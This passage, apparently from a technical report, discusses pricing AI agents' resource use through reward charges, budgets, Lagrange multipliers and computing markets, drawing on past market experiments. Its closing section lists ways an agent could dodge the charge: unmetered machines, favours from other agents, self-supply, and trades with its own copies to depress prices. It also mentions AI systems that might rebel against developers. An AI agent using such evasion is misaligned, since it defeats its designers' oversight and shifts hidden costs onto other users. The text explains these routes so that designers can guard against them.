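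This project also passes one half of the Kaldor-Hicks test and fails the other. It fails Kaldor's version because the owner couldn't compensate the cleaner, but it passes Hicks's version because the cleaner couldn't pay the owner enough to give it up.

The price charge is based on what other users would pay for the resource, so it assumes that they have no right to it. That is reasonable for warehouse space they would have had to rent anyway, but harder to defend for a river that a village has always drunk from. There, a designer would have to estimate the villagers' willingness to accept, meaning the least compensation they would take for losing the water, which can't be read from market prices.

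Some views of property rights forbid taking anything without the owner's consent, whatever the benefit to others. Railton notes that a single owner could then block a railway, or demand a payment far greater than the harm it would cause. A compromise is to build first and pay each owner an amount that someone else judges fair. Railton doubts that this should satisfy people who take property rights most seriously.

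### Those who make no bids

Children, animals and people not yet born can't bid for anything. Some adults may also be outside the market, such as farmers who grow their own food with water from a stream. An agent that buys the land upstream pays what the land is worth to other buyers, and the farmers' harvest doesn't affect that price. National guidance can also leave people out, as the UK government's manual does by counting only effects on UK residents.

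A guardian can sometimes bid on behalf of someone who can't. OMB's 2023 guidance says that analysts can rarely measure what a child would pay for better health, but that parents' choices offer some evidence. It recommends valuing children's health at least as highly as adults' unless there is specific and compelling evidence against doing so. But guardians bid with their own money, so a poor parent's bid understates a child's need, just as the cleaner's $2 understates the misery of a hot evening.

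For animals, the guardian might be a charity that buys a meadow to protect nesting birds. The amount it can pay depends on its donors' incomes and how fond they are of birds, and could stay the same even if twice as many birds nested there. If the charity is outbid, the birds' loss adds nothing to the agent's price charge. Friedman lists the assumption that all values are values to humans among the obvious faults of Marshall's measure.

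Discounting only determines how much future people's losses count once somebody has estimated them, though it is sometimes treated as a way to include those people. The UK government's February 2026 manual discounts most benefits at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, 3% until year 75 and 2.5% after that. A benefit of £1,000 in a hundred years counts as about £51 today. The manual discounts effects on life and health at 1.5%, which would make the same benefit worth about £226. HM Treasury published the findings of its *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026) later in the year.

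The gap between £51 and £226 comes from the same reasoning as distributional weights. If future people are richer, an extra pound will do them less good, but an extra year of healthy life will be worth just as much. By the same logic, if an agent's activities made future people poorer than people today, their financial losses should count for more. Railton accepts discounting future prices when measuring well-being accurately requires it, but warns that discounting well-being itself can mismeasure what future people lose.

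### When rich agents set the price

An agent's growing wealth can make prices less informative about everyone else. Suppose a town has 100 sacks of grain for sale each week and can't get more. Residents spend $200 a week on grain whatever the price, and an agent starts buying grain to make fuel. The price per sack is total spending, including the agent's, divided by 100.

| Agent's weekly spending | Price per sack | Sacks left for residents | Price rise if residents' spending doubled |
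|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | 100 | 100% |
| $200 | $4 | 50 | 50% |
| $1,800 | $20 | 10 | 10% |

If a harsh winter made residents willing to spend twice as much, the price would double in the first row but rise only from $20 to $22 in the last. The price in the last row still equals what residents would pay for one more sack, but most of the money spent on sacks now comes from the agent.

Charging the agent for the residents' exact loss wouldn't fix this. Going from 100 sacks to 10 costs the residents about $461, measured by the area under their demand curve. An agent prepared to spend $1,800 a week could easily afford that, even if the residents were starving. If they had ten times as much to spend on grain, the same loss of food would count as $4,605.

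The agent with $1,800 is large enough to move the price, but a thousand agents with $1.80 each would together move it by the same amount. Each would be a price-taker, and its price charge would be accurate. But the next-best user of the grain it bought would usually be another agent, so the charge would mostly measure other agents' losses. As agents' share of spending grows, a designer who wants to protect people needs to track how much grain people get, as well as its price.

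### What takes the place of wealth in AUP

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does not weight losses by wealth, because its penalty does not include anyone's money. What counts depends on the auxiliary goals that an agent's designers choose and the units they use to measure them.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, feeding people and delivering parcels, with prospects of 10 and 30. A plan that halves the first prospect and leaves the second unchanged has a penalty of 5, which is 0.125 after dividing by the scale of 40. If the designers award ten points for each meal instead of one, the penalty becomes 50 and the scale 130, so the ratio rises to about 0.38, although the plan deprives people of the same number of meals. Dividing by the scale cancels a change of units only if every goal's units change by the same factor.

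The designers could correct that by giving each goal equal weight, but they would still have to decide which goals to include. Ten goals that need parcels and one that needs food would make the penalty much more sensitive to parcels than to food. Randomly chosen goals don't favour rich people the way prices do, but they protect the food supply only if some of them happen to depend on it.

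## Putting the charge into an agent's objective or budget

A designer who wants an agent to respond to the price charge has to decide what to meter and which price to apply. The designer can then subtract the charge from the agent's reward, or make the agent pay real money from a limited budget.

### What to meter

The meter should count whatever the agent makes unavailable to others, even if the agent doesn't use it. An agent that reserves 40 computing hours and runs programs for 10 has taken 40, unless someone else can use the rest. Programs also need several resources at once. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues point out in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that memory is useless without some processor time. If an agent fills a machine's memory and leaves the processor idle, it has in effect taken the processor too.

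The choice of unit also matters. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, though they note that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the software that splits up the text. They prefer tokens to arithmetic operations because a more efficient model can do the same work, and replace the same human labour, with half the operations. For a charge based on market prices, that efficiency is a reason to prefer operations or processor time. If a job needs half as much computing, other people can use the other half, so the charge should fall.

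### Which price to use

Neither the price before an agent's large purchase nor the price after it matches what the other users lose. Charging the earlier price lets the agent take too much, while charging the later price gives it a reason to buy less.

The designer can avoid both problems by estimating in advance what the price would be after each hour the agent takes, and charging about $2 for the first hour, $4 for the twentieth and $6 for the fortieth. The total for 40 hours is $160, the same as the agent's Clarke payment. However, the designer needs an estimate of the other users' demand, and it has to come from someone other than the agent, because the agent would gain from a low estimate.

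Durable goods need a rent instead of a purchase price. Suppose an agent buys a server for $8,000, uses it for a month and sells it for $7,750. At an interest rate of 0.5% a month, the charge should be:

rent = fall in value + interest = $250 + $40 = $290

Charging $8,000 for a month's use would assume that the agent had destroyed the server. If the agent does destroy it, the resale value is zero and the charge under the formula is the full $8,000 plus interest. The same rent applies even if the agent's owner already had the server and never received an invoice, because someone else could have rented it.

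### Credit for sales and output

An agent that returns ten unused hours to the pool has given something back, so it seems fair to reduce its charge. If the designer gives full credit for everything the agent sells, the reward becomes:

R′ = R + λ · (value of sales − cost of inputs)

The term in brackets is profit. Suppose the retailer's agent can charge its van batteries at night for $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and sell the electricity the next evening for $0.30. At a weight of 1, trading 1,000 kilowatt-hours earns it 100 points, as much as delivering all the stock. The trading may help other people by moving electricity to a time when it is scarcer. But the designer wanted to limit the agent's side effects, and this objective gives the agent a reason to start a second business, where it loses no points for unpriced harm.

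If the designer gives no credit, the agent has no reason to return hours it doesn't need. A reasonable compromise is to refund those hours at the price the agent was charged. The total charge then can't fall below zero, and the agent can't profit by buying before a price rise. The agent also earns nothing for repairing a broken server, so a designer who wants repairs has to include them in the task.

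### The weight and the size of the reward

The weight λ sets how many units of reward the agent gives up per dollar of charge. Suppose an agent gains 5 units of reward from each computing hour and takes the price as given. It keeps taking hours until the price reaches 5/λ dollars. If the price is 2 + 0.1x dollars when the agent has x hours, the agent stops at 30 hours and a price of $5 when λ is 1, and at 5 hours and a price of $2.50 when λ is 2.

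| Reward per hour | Weight | Hours taken | Loss to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 30 | $105 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | $11.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | $700 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100 | $700 |

An agent that gains 1,000 units per hour takes the whole pool at either weight, because no other user would pay more than $12 for an hour. It would take none only if the weight reached 500. At that weight, the agent that gains 5 units would pay at most one cent for an hour, so it could do no work.

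Taking all 100 hours could be right if the agent is predicting where a flood will strike. But if the reward of 1,000 is a typing error, or is given for reports that nobody reads, the other users still lose $700. The charge makes an agent weigh costs against its stated reward, but it doesn't limit the agent's impact when that reward is wrong.

A limit on the total reward does provide a bound. If the agent can never earn more than 100 units, then at a weight of 1 it will never accept a charge above $100, since it would do better by doing nothing. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes something similar for AI systems that might rebel against their developers. It recommends training them to value extra resources less and less, for example with the utility function

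u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. The first $100 adds 0.63 to utility, and everything beyond $500 adds less than 0.01. Such a system would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of any larger sum. A price charge subtracts dollars at a constant rate, so without a similar limit on the reward, a large enough error will outweigh any charge.

### A budget the agent has to spend from

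A designer can also give the agent a fixed amount of money and make it pay for what it uses. With $150, the agent can buy 30 hours at $5 each, whether it gains 5 units per hour or 1,000, and the other users lose $105 in either case. When demand slopes downward, other users lose at most the final price times the number of hours the agent buys, so its purchases can't cost them more than $150.

With only a budget, unspent money may be worth nothing to the agent, so an agent that gained only a hundredth of a unit per hour would still buy 30 hours. With a charge at a weight of 1, it would buy none. A charge and a budget work well together because the charge discourages waste and the budget limits the damage from a badly chosen reward.

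*Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, an old proposal for software agents that move between computers, relies on the same limit. The agents buy computing from their hosts with a scarce currency, which limits how far they can overload a host. The limit fails if an agent can earn, borrow or steal more money, or if each copy it makes of itself gets a new budget.

Telling agents their budget doesn't reliably keep them within it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents limits on tokens, calls to other software or steps, and told them at every turn how much remained. Before budget training, the larger of two models solved 37% of office-style tasks within a 36-step limit, and the smaller solved 19%.

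Lamb and colleagues then trained the agents with different rewards. They measured how often each version finished a task within budget and compared that rate with the best version's rate at the same budget. The table gives the average gap for five of the rewards across eight experiments.

| Treatment of spending during training | Gap to the best version, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent at the limit | 7.56 |
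| Give no reward if it overspends | 3.33 |
| Give a reward of −1 if it overspends | 6.00 |
| Subtract a cost from the first action onwards | 3.75 |
| Combine a learned price for overspending with a penalty for its size | 2.92 |

Subtracting a cost from the first action, the closest of these to a price charge, did fairly well. Stopping agents at the limit worked worst of the five, probably because the agents never saw how an overlong attempt would have ended. The reward of −1 generally produced the fewest overruns, but it may also have made agents give up on tasks they could have finished. Lamb and colleagues used a single random seed in each setting, so differences of less than a point may not mean much. None of the rewards produced perfect compliance, so an agent in real use would still need an outside limit.

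Some agents learned to economise on steps by making more calls in each one when they had fewer steps. With only 10 steps, agents trained on three of the budget-based rewards made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever the budget.

### A price that rises until use meets a limit

A third approach fixes the quantity and lets the price adjust. The agent maximises its reward on the condition that its average use C stays at or below a limit d. This is called a constrained decision problem. The designer turns the limit into a price μ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and the agent maximises R − μ · (C − d). After each round the price changes:

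μ(next) = max(0, μ(now) + η · (C − d))

The number η sets the size of the adjustment. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) alternates this update with improvements to the agent's behaviour. The price rises when use is above the limit, which gives the agent more reason to use less in the next round, and falls when use is below the limit, though never below zero.

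A similar rule can spread a budget over time. In *Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (2026), the multiplier rises when a bidder spends more in a round than its target, the total budget divided by the number of rounds. An agent with $150 for ten days would have a target of $15 a day.

The multiplier is a shadow price, but it measures the agent's gain, not other people's loss. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching a network of linked facts, has separate multipliers for tokens, delay and the number of links it uses. At the best solution, each multiplier equals the extra accuracy the system would gain from one more unit of that resource. In the computing pool with a limit of 30 hours, the multiplier would settle around 5 for the agent that gains 5 units per hour and around 1,000 for the agent that gains 1,000. If the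 agents take exactly 30 hours each day, the other users lose $105 in both cases. An auditor who read the multiplier as a measure of impact would think the second agent did 200 times as much harm.

The limit also applies only to the agent's average use. If every hour is worth 5 units to the agent, it takes all 100 hours when the price is below 5 and none when the price is above 5. With η = 0.1, the price rises by 7 after a day when the agent takes every hour and falls by 3 after a day when it takes none, so the agent takes the whole pool on about three days in ten. Its use averages 30 hours a day, which meets the limit, but the others lose $2,100 over ten days, compared with $1,050 if the agent took 30 hours every day.

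Averaging over different tasks causes a similar problem. Lamb and colleagues note that an agent can exceed tight budgets and make up for it by staying under generous ones, so they learned a separate price for each budget.

### Early markets for computing

Computer scientists let programs pay for computing long before today's AI agents. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposed auctioning processor time and managing storage through negotiations between buyers and sellers.

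*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) built a working version on a network of office workstations. An idle machine sold its next slice of time, usually 15 to 60 seconds, in a second-price auction. A program that won could divide its funds among smaller programs running on other machines, but it couldn't create money by doing so. If a program used more time than it had bought, the system shut it down unless it could pay for an extension.

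Spawn did about 90% of the work that the same machines could have done without a market. Doubling the time slices from 60 to 120 seconds reduced the overhead from 10.3% to 7.6%. Each program's share of computing time roughly followed its share of funding. When a program with 70% of the funding joined two others, it got about 60% of the machines' time.

The prices were less suitable for measuring loss. When a third program doubled the total funding, the average price doubled from about $0.0033 to $0.0067 a second, although the number of machines stayed the same. A price in an internal currency therefore depends on how much of that currency the operator hands out. Prices also varied between auctions. In a test with three bidders who received $1, $2 and $3 before each auction, the price averaged $6 but ranged from $3 to $8, so a charge based on a single auction could be half the average.

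If only one program bid for a slice, it paid nothing. That is the right charge when nobody else has a use for the time, but the price can also be zero because a rival is holding back to keep it down. Waldspurger and colleagues acknowledged that Spawn had no real protection against users who forged its currency.

Google tried a larger market inside the company. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, described six auctions over several months in which engineering teams used budget dollars to trade long-term rights to processors, memory and disk space. The starting price for each resource was its cost multiplied by a number that was larger in busier data centres. The auction then raised the price wherever demand exceeded supply:

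price(next) = price(now) + the smaller of α · excess demand and δ

This price rule resembles the rule for the multiplier, except that prices never fall during an auction and can't rise by more than δ in one round. Stokely and colleagues rejected the VCG mechanism because it would take too much computation and wouldn't give everyone the same price per unit. Their auction took a few minutes to run with about 100 bidders and 100 resources.

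Most of the successful bids were for space in underused data centres, and most of the offers to sell came from crowded ones, as the company had intended. Some teams paid far more to stay in a crowded data centre because moving their software would have been expensive. Their bids gave the company a measure of that cost without a manager having to ask about it.

Bidders also became better at predicting prices. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between the most a winning team would have paid and the price it paid fell from 0.92% to 0.09%. The share of trades that went through was less steady, rising from 58.9% to 88.2% and then falling to 50.0%. Before Google set minimum prices, some teams bid almost nothing, hoping nobody else wanted the space. Others learned to profit from price differences between auctions. Google also redesigned its budgeting, partly to discourage hoarding.

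Despite such trials, computing markets were slow to spread. Buyers had to estimate their needs in advance and put a value on them. Shneidman and colleagues asked, for example, what four hours of processor time is worth to a researcher a week before a conference deadline. They also warned that internal currencies can lose value as new users arrive with fresh money, or run short when people hoard them. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* reports on two working auction systems for shared research computers. Some users wouldn't accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the designers let them buy immediately at a higher price. The designers also suggested a tax on savings to deal with problems in users' budgets.

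### Markets among AI agents

The argument for using prices assumes that trade brings a price close to the value of the next-best use. Recent experiments suggest that AI agents don't always trade well enough for that. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic market experiments with language models in place of people. Buyers and sellers posted offers until they agreed on a trade. The models' prices approached the competitive level more slowly than people's did, or never reached it, and the goods went to the right buyers less often. Behavior also varied widely between models.

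Results can be much worse when there is only one buyer. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents formed chains of translators, and each agent had to pay for its own computing. A lone buyer learned to bid almost nothing, so agents further up the chain couldn't cover their costs and the market failed. With more competitors, the success rate rose and became steadier. A charge based on the lone buyer's price would have been close to zero, even though the work cost something to do.

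A market with more trading isn't necessarily better. *BLAST* (2026) compared language-model agents with a simple rule-based program in a market for radio frequencies. In the more varied of two scenarios, the language models made 84 trades to the program's 25 in first-price auctions, and 54 to its 22 in second-price auctions. Efficiency gains were mixed, and the frequencies were divided slightly less equally.

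These markets may improve as models do, and agents could make some prices more accurate by searching and negotiating at very little cost. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect such savings but also warn of congestion and of prices that are harder to see. For now, a designer has more reason to trust a price set by many different bidders than one set by a few copies of the same model.

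### How an agent could avoid the charge

An agent can lower its charge without taking less from other people if some of what it uses isn't measured or priced. It might run work on an unmetered machine, get another agent to do the work as a favour, or switch to an unpriced input, such as the pavement outside the warehouse. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because training will favour whatever lowers the charge.

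The best protection is a meter the agent doesn't control. For their token tax, Irwin and colleagues suggest that the companies renting out the computers keep their own logs, which tax authorities could compare with the AI developer's figures. A developer might otherwise report too few tokens, leave out the hidden text a model produces while reasoning, or claim to have used a different model. An agent's designer could likewise rely on the data centre's records and refuse to run jobs that don't appear in them.

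Self-supply is harder to detect. An agent with its own servers or solar panels can avoid buying computing or electricity, just as a company might run its own model to avoid a token tax. The designer should charge the agent the market rent for that equipment, but first has to know it exists. Irwin and colleagues propose research into registers of advanced chips and into secure hardware that can confirm how a chip is being used.

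The agent could also try to change the price. A large buyer can lower it by holding back demand, and the refineries in the permit experiment learned to push it to zero. An agent might trade with its own copies to create a misleadingly low price. A designer can exclude trades by the agent and its affiliates when calculating the price, or take the price from a larger market elsewhere. But an outside price doesn't rise as the agent takes more of the pool, so if the agent is large, an independent source has to supply the full forecast.

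For cases where nobody can verify how many tokens a company used, Irwin and colleagues suggest a "norm" rate based on the average for that type of model. Regulators would apply it when a company reports suspiciously low use. This limits how much a company can gain by lying, but it could also penalise one that has found a way to do the same work with fewer tokens. An agent that expected to be charged for average use regardless would have no reason to use fewer tokens.
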